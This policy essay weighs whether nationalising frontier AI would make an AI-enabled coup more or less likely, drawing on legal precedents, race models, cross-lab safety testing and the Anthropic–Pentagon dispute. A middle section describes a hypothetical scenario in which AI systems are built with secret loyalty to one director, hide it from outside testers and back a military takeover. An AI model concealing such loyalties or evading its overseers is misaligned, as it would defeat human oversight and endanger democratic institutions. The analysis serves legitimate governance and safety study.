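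The ruling may also affect lower-ranking officers and civil servants, but the Court did not say whether the president can remove them directly. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that she found the majority's language "extraordinarily broad", although other precedents still protect federal workers. If later courts read the ruling as broadly as she fears, the president could directly fire scientists working on a national AI project.

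Congress could keep some control by requiring Senate confirmation for the project's leaders, a quorum of board members for any decision, and a supermajority that included someone from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service points out that a quorum rule gives the Senate leverage, because a board without enough members cannot act until the Senate confirms more. A president who fired every dissenter might therefore stall his own project. But Congress would have to write these rules into the law that created the project. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that a president would probably veto any later attempt to reduce his power, so Congress would need enough votes to override him.

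*Slaughter* therefore supports the claim that a takeover would give the president final command. It also narrows the difference between a takeover and the present arrangement, because the agencies that regulate private AI companies, including the FTC, now answer more directly to the president, and he can use them against a private developer.

### Why armies that could seize power do not

Aschenbrenner is right that the American military has never used its power to take over the country. But the institutions he credits for this depend on people. A general who wants to overthrow the government needs many soldiers to help him or at least stand aside.

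Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Even coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. According to the paper, this is because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

What soldiers expect one another to do in a coup matters as much as their loyalty. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, so most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won. They seize a radio station and announce victory, or gather the generals, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and count on nobody objecting. A small minority can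 succeed this way, but when officers expect their colleagues to refuse, the first to join a plot takes a great risk.

Soldiers also have a legal reason to refuse. In *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 case on presidential immunity, Sotomayor imagined a president ordering a Navy commando team to assassinate a political rival. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse even if the president were immune from prosecution. It quotes the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check".

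Civilian officials restrain a president in a similar way. Rozenshtein argues that the main limits on presidential control have been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. President Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened. Officials can delay or misread an instruction, or never hear of it. These problems often obstruct lawful policies, so a president has good reasons to want to reduce them.

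An army's refusal to obey is a weaker safeguard against elected leaders who remove the limits on their power one at a time, because no single order need be shocking enough to make soldiers disobey. Davidson cites Venezuela, a democracy for decades before its leaders gradually made it authoritarian. The long record of American restraint that Aschenbrenner cites is therefore better evidence against a sudden military coup than against a gradual takeover.

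### Three ways AI weakens the need for cooperation

The Forethought coup report describes three conditions under which a small group would no longer need other people's consent. With singular loyalty, an AI workforce puts obedience to one leader or small group above the law and institutions. With secret loyalty, AI appears to serve an institution but covertly works for someone else. Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable systems. For all three, the report assumes much stronger AI than existed when it came out in April 2025.

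One of its scenarios combines them. In 2030 the US government merges frontier development into Project Prometheus and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. The events then run as follows:

1. The project builds an AI that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
2. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.
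3. His AI workforce hides this loyalty in each new generation. Outside testers find nothing, because the project is far ahead of them.
4. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that carry the hidden loyalty.
5. The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The president is the victim in this scenario. He has the legal right to fire Reeves, and after *Slaughter* he would have it even if Congress had tried to protect the position, but by the fifth step that right has no practical effect. A takeover can give the president formal command while leaving actual command with the person who controls the AI.

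The scenario depends more on monopoly than on public ownership. A company's chief executive could carry out the first two steps just as easily. The third step works because no other developer is advanced enough to examine the project's systems, and the fourth works because the armed forces rely on a single source. A private company far enough ahead of its rivals would create the same danger.

### What a president gains and what a chief executive already has

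A takeover would help a president most in gaining exclusive access to frontier AI. Davidson told AXRP that company leaders will have this access by default, while a head of state would have to intervene substantially in how the companies develop AI. A takeover would be such an intervention. It could also make the advantage last longer. A company's lead normally ends when a competitor catches up, but the government could stop anyone else from trying, which could produce a lead of many years, according to the Forethought report.

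A president is better placed than a chief executive to benefit from AI systems that are loyal to one person, with or without a takeover. A president can argue openly that military machines should obey the commander in chief, whereas a chief executive can demand obedience from the company's AI systems but has no plausible claim on the army's. Davidson thinks loyal military robots could be enough for a coup, even without a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan would then be obvious.

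The president could pursue this plan through contracts, without a takeover. A takeover would remove suppliers who might refuse him, but he may need only one who agrees, and sometimes he doesn't need a supplier's agreement. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump set up to cut the federal workforce, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their future. Anyone can download and run Llama, so Meta could not have withheld it.

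Building secret loyalty into an AI model would mainly tempt insiders at a developer, since a president can ask for loyalty in public. It is also technically risky, because training records might expose the plot, or a researcher might invent a better test years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Moving development into the government would shift the temptation from chief executives to the project's director. Fewer independent experts would be able to catch him, and every system the government used could share the same hidden loyalty.

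A takeover would, almost by definition, prevent one kind of coup, in which a private company overthrows the state. In the report's example, a company automates its own research and then most other work, raises trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to build swarms of tiny drones, which attack key officials and patrol the capital.

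Nothing much like this has happened in a rich democracy. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no weapons manufacturer using its own products to stage a coup, because manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons and several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company could act without conspiring with others.

Davidson guesses the United States has about a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup, a figure he calls "very made up". The figure covers coups by both presidents and companies, so it does not show whether a takeover would make a coup more likely. He thinks a national project very carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the situation in 2025, when little constrained either the companies or a president who wanted their models without safeguards. He expects several well-regulated projects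 to be safer still.

### How far machines could replace soldiers

Davidson and his coauthors acknowledged in 2025 that military AI was not yet autonomous or widespread enough for a coup. But a plotter would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Davidson thinks a tenth of the machines might be enough if they were loyal to the plotter and the others did nothing in a crisis. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons shows that the military does not want to rule them out.

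It may be very hard for anyone to control such an army secretly. Davidson expects hundreds of different AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and security officers checking the designs, rather than robots replacing soldiers one for one. A force openly loyal to the president would be easier to arrange, provided the president could overcome the political opposition.

AI could take over civilian work sooner than military work. By April 2026 federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, with 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The count does not show how many uses replace an official's judgment. But Rozenshtein argues that a president could use existing tools to monitor employees and check their decisions against his preferences. If civilian automation comes first,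 a president may for a time have obedient agencies while the army can still refuse his orders.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law, so that they too might refuse unlawful orders. It calls agents without this constraint "AI henchmen", which in government might follow unlawful orders more readily than human employees do. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why. Human officials may fear prosecution under the next president, have legal protection when they refuse to break the law, and bring moral commitments of their own. An AI system would have none of these reasons to refuse unless someone designed it to.

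Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* asks whether military robots should refuse clearly unlawful orders. In an attempted coup, though, people may disagree about whether an order is lawful. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* argues that law is a better guide for machines than morality because it has written sources and procedures for settling disputes. But those procedures may take longer than a coup, which can be over in a day.

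Existing law may not require military AI to refuse illegal orders. In the past, human operators have been responsible for the legality of what a drone does, and a president could insist that the machine itself should just follow orders. Davidson believes that an army of robots loyal to the president would violate the Constitution's intent, but he is not confident that its text forbids one.

A soldier's refusal to follow unlawful orders depends on a conscience the president did not choose, while a robot's refusal would depend on rules that somebody has to write and can later change. In a single state project, that person would work for the president. With several private suppliers, the president might only have to find one willing to drop the rules. Davidson suggests having one company's AI control a robot and letting another company's AI shut it down, so that the president would need both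 companies to give in.

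## What competition among AI labs prevents and what it does not

As the number of labs grows, refusal becomes a weaker check and detection a stronger one, and a simple calculation shows how quickly each changes. Whether competitors can act as a counterweight to the leading lab depends more on how close the nearest one is to it than on how many labs there are.

### Refusal and detection as the number of labs grows

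Suppose that n labs can each supply a capability the government wants, and that each independently refuses with probability r. The government goes without only if all n refuse, which happens with probability r^n. Now suppose that one lab is misusing its AI, for its own ends or on the government's behalf, and that each of the other n − 1 labs independently detects this with probability d. They all miss it with probability (1 − d)^(n − 1), so at least one detects it with probability 1 − (1 − d)^(n − 1).

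The table shows the result for r = 0.5 and d = 0.3. Both values are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a lab would refuse or notice.

| Arrangement | Every lab refuses | At least one rival detects | Detection if shared pressure silences all rivals half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One private lab | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two private labs | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| Four private labs | 6% | 66% | 33% |
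| One state project | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Going from one lab to four cuts the chance of denying the government the capability from 50 percent to about 6 percent and raises the chance of detection from zero to about 66 percent. Both chances are zero for a state project because it has no rivals and no right to refuse its own government. Its staff could still resign or leak, but the formulas cover only organizations.

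On these numbers, merging four labs into a state project would reduce the chance of refusal very little, because four competing suppliers would rarely all have refused anyway. The main loss would be detection by rival labs. Taking over a single dominant lab would mainly remove the chance of refusal, because that lab could have said no but had no rivals watching it.

The formulas also assume that labs decide independently, which may be wrong. On 29 September the heads of the leading companies sat together at the White House for the signing of the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies that all want the president's goodwill may all keep quiet at once. If shared pressure silences all the rivals at once half the time, the chance of detection with four labs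 falls to about 33 percent, and adding more labs cannot raise it above 50 percent.

Labs can still make denial more likely by acting together. If four labs bound themselves by a single agreement that had a 50 percent chance of holding, the chance of denial would go back up from 6 percent to 50 percent. With Davidson's two-company robot, either company can block an order. If each would independently do so half the time, the chance that at least one does is 75 percent. But the purchase contract would have to require this design, and a president who planned to misuse the robots would leave that requirement out.

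A detection rate of 30 percent may be an overestimate. If each rival had only a 5 percent chance of noticing a misuse, at least one of three rivals would notice it about 14 percent of the time. Rivals mostly see the products a lab releases, and a lab working on a classified contract would show them very little.

### How close the leading labs are

A dozen weak rivals would do little to check the leading lab, and in late 2026 outsiders cannot easily tell how large its lead is.

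The companies have begun to publish some evidence. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. The record runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and includes an unreleased November model. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own curve, which goes back to the first Claude model in 2023, and with internal capability scores. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

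So both companies have models that the public cannot use, and public rankings leave these out. They also measure the wrong things for this purpose. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* combines nine tests under the headings of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It has no heading for hacking or military planning, so two models with equal scores might differ greatly in how well they could attack or defend a network.

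Loss depends on the text used to measure it, so loss curves from two companies are comparable only if both use the same text. Neither disclosure shows that OpenAI or Anthropic is well ahead of the other, and neither covers Google, Meta or xAI. It is therefore uncertain whether any of these companies could act as a check on another.

Even a short lead could matter. Anthropic's three internal models date from a period of about four months, so a rival a few months behind might face a model one or two generations newer than its own. But catching up may cost less than outsiders assume. 凤凰网 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations each to train, and often far less. If he is right, a lack of money is a smaller barrier to rivals than many people think, and a lack of know-how is a larger one.

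When labs have similar capabilities, they are better able to check one another's power, but one lab's refusal is less effective because another can do the work instead. A lab far ahead of the rest could refuse more effectively, but nobody would be able to resist it.

### When labs have tested each other's models

The best evidence on detection comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. In tests of whether models make things up, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions.

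Anthropic's tests revealed more serious problems. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often went along with attempted misuse and gave detailed instructions related to drug production, biological weapons and terrorist scenarios. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

In this case, a competitor did detect dangerous behavior in products already on sale, and it told the public. But both companies had agreed to the tests and had relaxed some safeguards to make them possible. OpenAI warned that exact comparisons were unfair because each lab knew its own models better, and that the tests were deliberately difficult and did not represent ordinary use. The tests also measured how a model behaves when a user pushes it. They could not show whether the people running a lab were misusing a model that nobody outside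 the lab had seen, the kind of misuse that matters most here.

The arrangement was also fragile. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests. The companies later failed to conclude a formal agreement, though The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* that they had come close. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) relayed a podcast's summary of that reporting and wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

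In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed that the leading AI companies review each other's models before release and discuss safety on a call every few weeks, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months."

Ehsan explains why a lab might still refuse to take part. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning also creates legal risk. Musk said a lab's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised the alarm. That liability would push labs to heed warnings, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to avoid receiving them. Requiring every lab to take part would remove the advantage of staying out.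 It might also benefit the largest labs, which could approve each other's models while the cost of testing kept smaller competitors away.

Anthropic and OpenAI also sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. An evaluator who finds misuse but cannot publish it has done only part of the job, because the misuse must also be exposed.

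One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it. Each would lose money if another caused a disaster, so each would have a reason to watch for dangerous behavior. The scheme would work less well against misuse that the government ordered, since an insurer probably couldn't make the president pay for damages.

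### Why more labs can make AI more dangerous

Competition has a cost, because labs that fear losing may spend less time on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of this problem. In it, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI:

- Each team has a capability c, which falls at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1.
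- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its level of precaution, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e, where e is enmity. The cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals this loss when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, this gives 50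 percent for two teams and 75 percent for four. A lone team has no rival to beat, so it takes full precautions. Halving enmity lowers the figure for four teams from 75 percent to 50.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number. This favors a project like Aschenbrenner's. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, their formula gives a 3 percent chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five.

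The model makes the strong assumptions that the first AI to arrive settles everything, that each team chooses its precautions once, and that there are no customers or regulators. It counts only accidents as failures, so an AI that worked perfectly for a tyrant would be a success for the team that built it. The model represents fear that a rival would abuse its AI only as greater enmity, which makes every team take more risks. So the distrust that leads labs to watch each other closely can also lead them to compete more recklessly.

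*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) applies similar reasoning to today's companies. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three labs race for 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk falls to 53 percent with two labs and rises to 81 percent with four or five.

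These figures depend on the 75 percent risk, which is an assumption. The estimated benefit of a common speed limit is more useful. The limit would cut the risk from 75 percent to 6 percent, or from 25 percent to about 4 percent if the race is less dangerous than assumed.

Most of the pressure to hurry comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival. With three labs, a lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by about 0.083. When the total is small, a hazard of 0.01 means roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Of the 0.083, the chance to take the prize accounts for 0.075, ordinary impatience for profit accounts for 0.0025, and the remaining 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Without any reward for arriving early, three separate labs would run a 12 percent risk of catastrophe.

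A government that wants to end the domestic race may be able to impose a common speed limit instead of taking over the labs. In Gan's model, a single lab would have no rival to beat and would go no faster than several labs under such a limit. The limit would leave more than one lab in a position to detect misuse, but it would have to bind every lab. If one lab slowed to the ideal pace alone, its rivals would cut the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk would fall only to 57 percent. The September accord sets no speed limit. The model leaves out foreign rivals, which could weaken the case for both a domestic speed limit and a merger.

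Publishing every research finding immediately would also end the race in this model, because no lab could get ahead. But a lab that published everything could no longer refuse anyone access to its findings, including the government and foreign rivals.

### When rivals hold back

Competing labs may sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. An outcome is stable if neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and mutual restraint are stable when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. The firms hold back to protect their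 own future profits, so they do not need to care about the public.

In this model, outcomes are worse when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that can build up a lead before its rival finds out is more tempted to break a tacit agreement to go slowly. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, with μ and e equal to 1, the risk for four teams rises from 75 to 80 percent when everyone knows everyone's capability, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. The conclusions differ because their teams choose only once, while the firms in the newer model can watch and respond. Real labs release AI systems repeatedly and react to each other, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this point.

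Events in late 2026 offer some support for the hopeful view. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. In November Pachocki suggested a common cap based on pretraining loss, to last until labs could monitor and understand their models well enough. The loss curves that his company and Anthropic published could make secret leads harder to build. But publishing a curve is much easier than slowing down, and Anthropic's charts include new internal models from September and November.

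*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about how people behave in races. In the experiment, paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised their own chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

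The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants did not behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to push players toward it, although that result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The study is weak evidence about AI executives because its participants were ordinary people playing for small stakes, and the risks fell on them alone. But it suggests that people in a race pay close attention to what their rival just did.

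### Whether labs also compete on safety

Competition can also encourage safety. Forethought's research note on a single Western project points out that labs have a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. Forethought expects these incentives to offset some of the pressure to cut corners, but does not claim to know which effect is larger.

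Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access to Mythos, which makes the decision a good example of restraint in a competitive market. The decision also publicized how capable the model was, so it was not purely a sacrifice. In the 2025 tests, Anthropic found problems with flattery of users and cooperation with misuse in OpenAI's models. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released shortly after the tests, did much better in both areas, but it also said it had already been working on them, so Anthropic's scrutiny may have changed little.

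Others expect competition to make labs cut corners on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company's decision to test less can force others to follow. Each ends up spending less on safety than it would like, and none gains much ground because they have all done the same. The paper adds that a rival's breakthrough can lead a lab to shorten its planned safety tests to respond quickly. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it does not measure how much safety work any lab has given up.

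Pressure for safety can also come from outside the market. The Information reported that OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies because employees and others feared the dangers of its AI, after a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its technology. Staff at a lab with no competitors might have the same fears.

Even if competition made every lab do more safety work, the labs might respond by developing AI faster, which would offset some of the extra protection. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that each lab devotes to safety from 5 percent to 25 percent cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 54 percent. The labs respond by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50 percent to 75 percent. Under a common speed limit, the same amount of safety work would cut the risk to 4 percent.

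Competition for customers is also more likely to produce reliable AI than AI that nobody can use to seize power. Customers can notice when an assistant makes things up, and a business may refuse to buy one that gives dangerous advice. But they cannot easily tell whether a lab has checked its models for hidden loyalties, and a customer who paid extra for those checks would be no safer from a coup than one who did not. Forethought notes that safeguards against coups take time and investment, which are harder to spare in a race.

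## When companies have refused the government

The calculation in the previous section gives every lab the same fixed chance of refusing. In practice, whether a company refuses depends on what the government wants, whether anyone else can supply it, and what officials can do to the company afterwards. Several American companies have refused security agencies since 2001. The earliest were communications firms, which hold records and devices that investigators need.

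### Qwest, Yahoo and Apple

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA asked telephone companies for their customers' call records, which show who called whom and when, but not what they said. Leslie Cauley reported in USA Today in May 2006 that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had agreed and that Qwest, which served about 14 million customers in the West, had refused. Qwest's lawyers doubted that the request was legal without a court order. They suggested that the NSA seek approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, or get a letter from the attorney general's office authorizing the request. Cauley's sources said the agency did neither because it feared it might be turned down. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the story, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that those two had contracted to supply records.

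Qwest may have lost government business because it refused. Cauley reported that the NSA had hinted that refusing could hurt the company's chances of winning classified contracts. Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time of the request, later claimed in court papers that the agency had withdrawn such work in retaliation. But he was defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him in 2007, so his word alone is weak evidence.

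Qwest's refusal protected its own customers, but the NSA kept collecting other people's records in bulk. Congress ended the practice only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, who had worked for an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. Carriers that cooperated with the government had little reason to regret it, because in 2008 Congress gave legal immunity to companies that had helped with warrantless wiretapping after the September 11 attacks.

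The Protect America Act, a temporary 2007 law, let officials order companies to hand over the communications of people thought to be abroad, without individual warrants. Yahoo refused the orders it received that November and argued in court that they violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The surveillance court ruled against the company in April 2008. The government threatened fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began to comply in May. An appeals court upheld the orders in August.

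Yahoo's challenge delayed the surveillance by about six months but strengthened the government's position, because officials could then show other companies a ruling that such orders were constitutional. Yahoo got no public support at the time because the public did not learn that it was the company in the case until 2013, and most of the papers stayed secret until 2014.

Apple's refusal was public from the first day. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone one of them had used. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's defenses against repeated passcode guesses. Apple argued that such a tool would endanger every iPhone owner and that the All Writs Act of 1789 did not authorize courts to demand it. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for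 a boycott. In a Pew survey, 51 percent of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent said it should not.

Six weeks after the order, the FBI dropped its request because an outside firm had broken into the phone. Apple had looked like the only company that could provide access, since iPhones accept only system software that Apple has signed. Apple never wrote the software, and no higher court decided whether the government could have forced it to. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not consulted all of its technical experts before going to court, and that a vendor had already been close to a solution.

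### Whether companies restrain presidents or free them

Rozenshtein's article *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) explains why and how communications companies resist the government. They have a financial motive, because customers want privacy, and often an ideological one. They can insist on formal legal process and contest it in court, as Yahoo did. They can design products that make surveillance harder, such as phones that even the manufacturer cannot unlock. They can also rally Congress and the public, as Apple tried to do.

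These methods work largely by bringing in other parts of the government. People under secret surveillance rarely know enough to sue, but the company that receives the order does, and it can afford lawyers. Its objections can also reach Congress and agencies concerned with trade or foreign relations. Rozenshtein does not think the result is always good, because a company that designs a product so that even a valid warrant cannot open it has overruled a decision that belonged to voters and their representatives.

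Jon Michaels, a law professor at UCLA, stresses the opposite danger. *All the President's Spies* (2008) describes how intelligence agencies used informal partnerships with companies to collect information while avoiding Congress and the courts. *Constitutional Coup* (2017) extends the argument to government contracting more broadly. Career civil servants have legal protection against dismissal, so they can tell a political appointee that a plan is unlawful or unwise. Contractors who hope for another contract have a strong reason to stay quiet. Public-records laws and many constitutional limits that apply to agencies also do not fully apply to the private firms that do their work. A president can therefore use contractors to avoid both the civil service and public law.

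Madison argued that judges would not be independent if the legislature controlled their pay, and a company's independence also depends largely on who pays it. Apple earns its money from the public, so it loses little if it angers the FBI. AI developers have more to lose because they also sell to the government.

Michaels also gives supporters of a takeover an argument that Aschenbrenner does not make. If contractors help presidents avoid civil servants, bringing AI development into the government should restore some of the civil servants' influence. The gain would be real if the project employed many career officials who were hard to fire, but small if AI did most of the work or if later courts read *Trump v. Slaughter* as letting the president dismiss ordinary staff.

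### The limits in Anthropic's contract

In 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to test these ideas against the military. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won similar agreements that summer.

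Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

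In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every Pentagon contract for AI services contain "any lawful use" language.

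Dario Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, given how serious a mistake would be. That objection might disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he was concerned that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged in a report declassified in 2023. No agency has enough staff to turn all that data into a file on every citizen, but an AI model might be able to do it. A contract that permits everything lawful could therefore permit much of what people mean by mass surveillance.

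### Why the Pentagon objected

The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would ever hold "any veto power" over the department and that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and accepted that the department makes military decisions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

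Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, gave a more practical reason. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to either limit. He argued that a commander under attack could not wait for the company to answer. This is the Pentagon's best point, although a limit with an exception procedure still gives the military more freedom than one without. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department before it acted that the company did not object to that use.

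In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the Pentagon's case without alleging bad faith. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he worries about the uncertainty when the military relies on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. As Ball argued, such a concern justifies dropping a supplier, which neither Anthropic nor the courts disputed, but not trying to ruin it.

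Michael made a more serious charge in his formal memorandum of 2 March, which the Pentagon used to justify the punishment. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the software might contain hidden backdoors. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government did not dispute this in Lin's court. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws and that it no longer trusted Anthropic to prevent them. Any developer's model could have such flaws, so the argument depended entirely on whether the government trusted Anthropic.

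### The threats and the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, and designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. In her order, Lin cited the contradiction between treating Anthropic as a danger and treating it as indispensable. She took it as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

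Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban covered Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power and also have military contracts.

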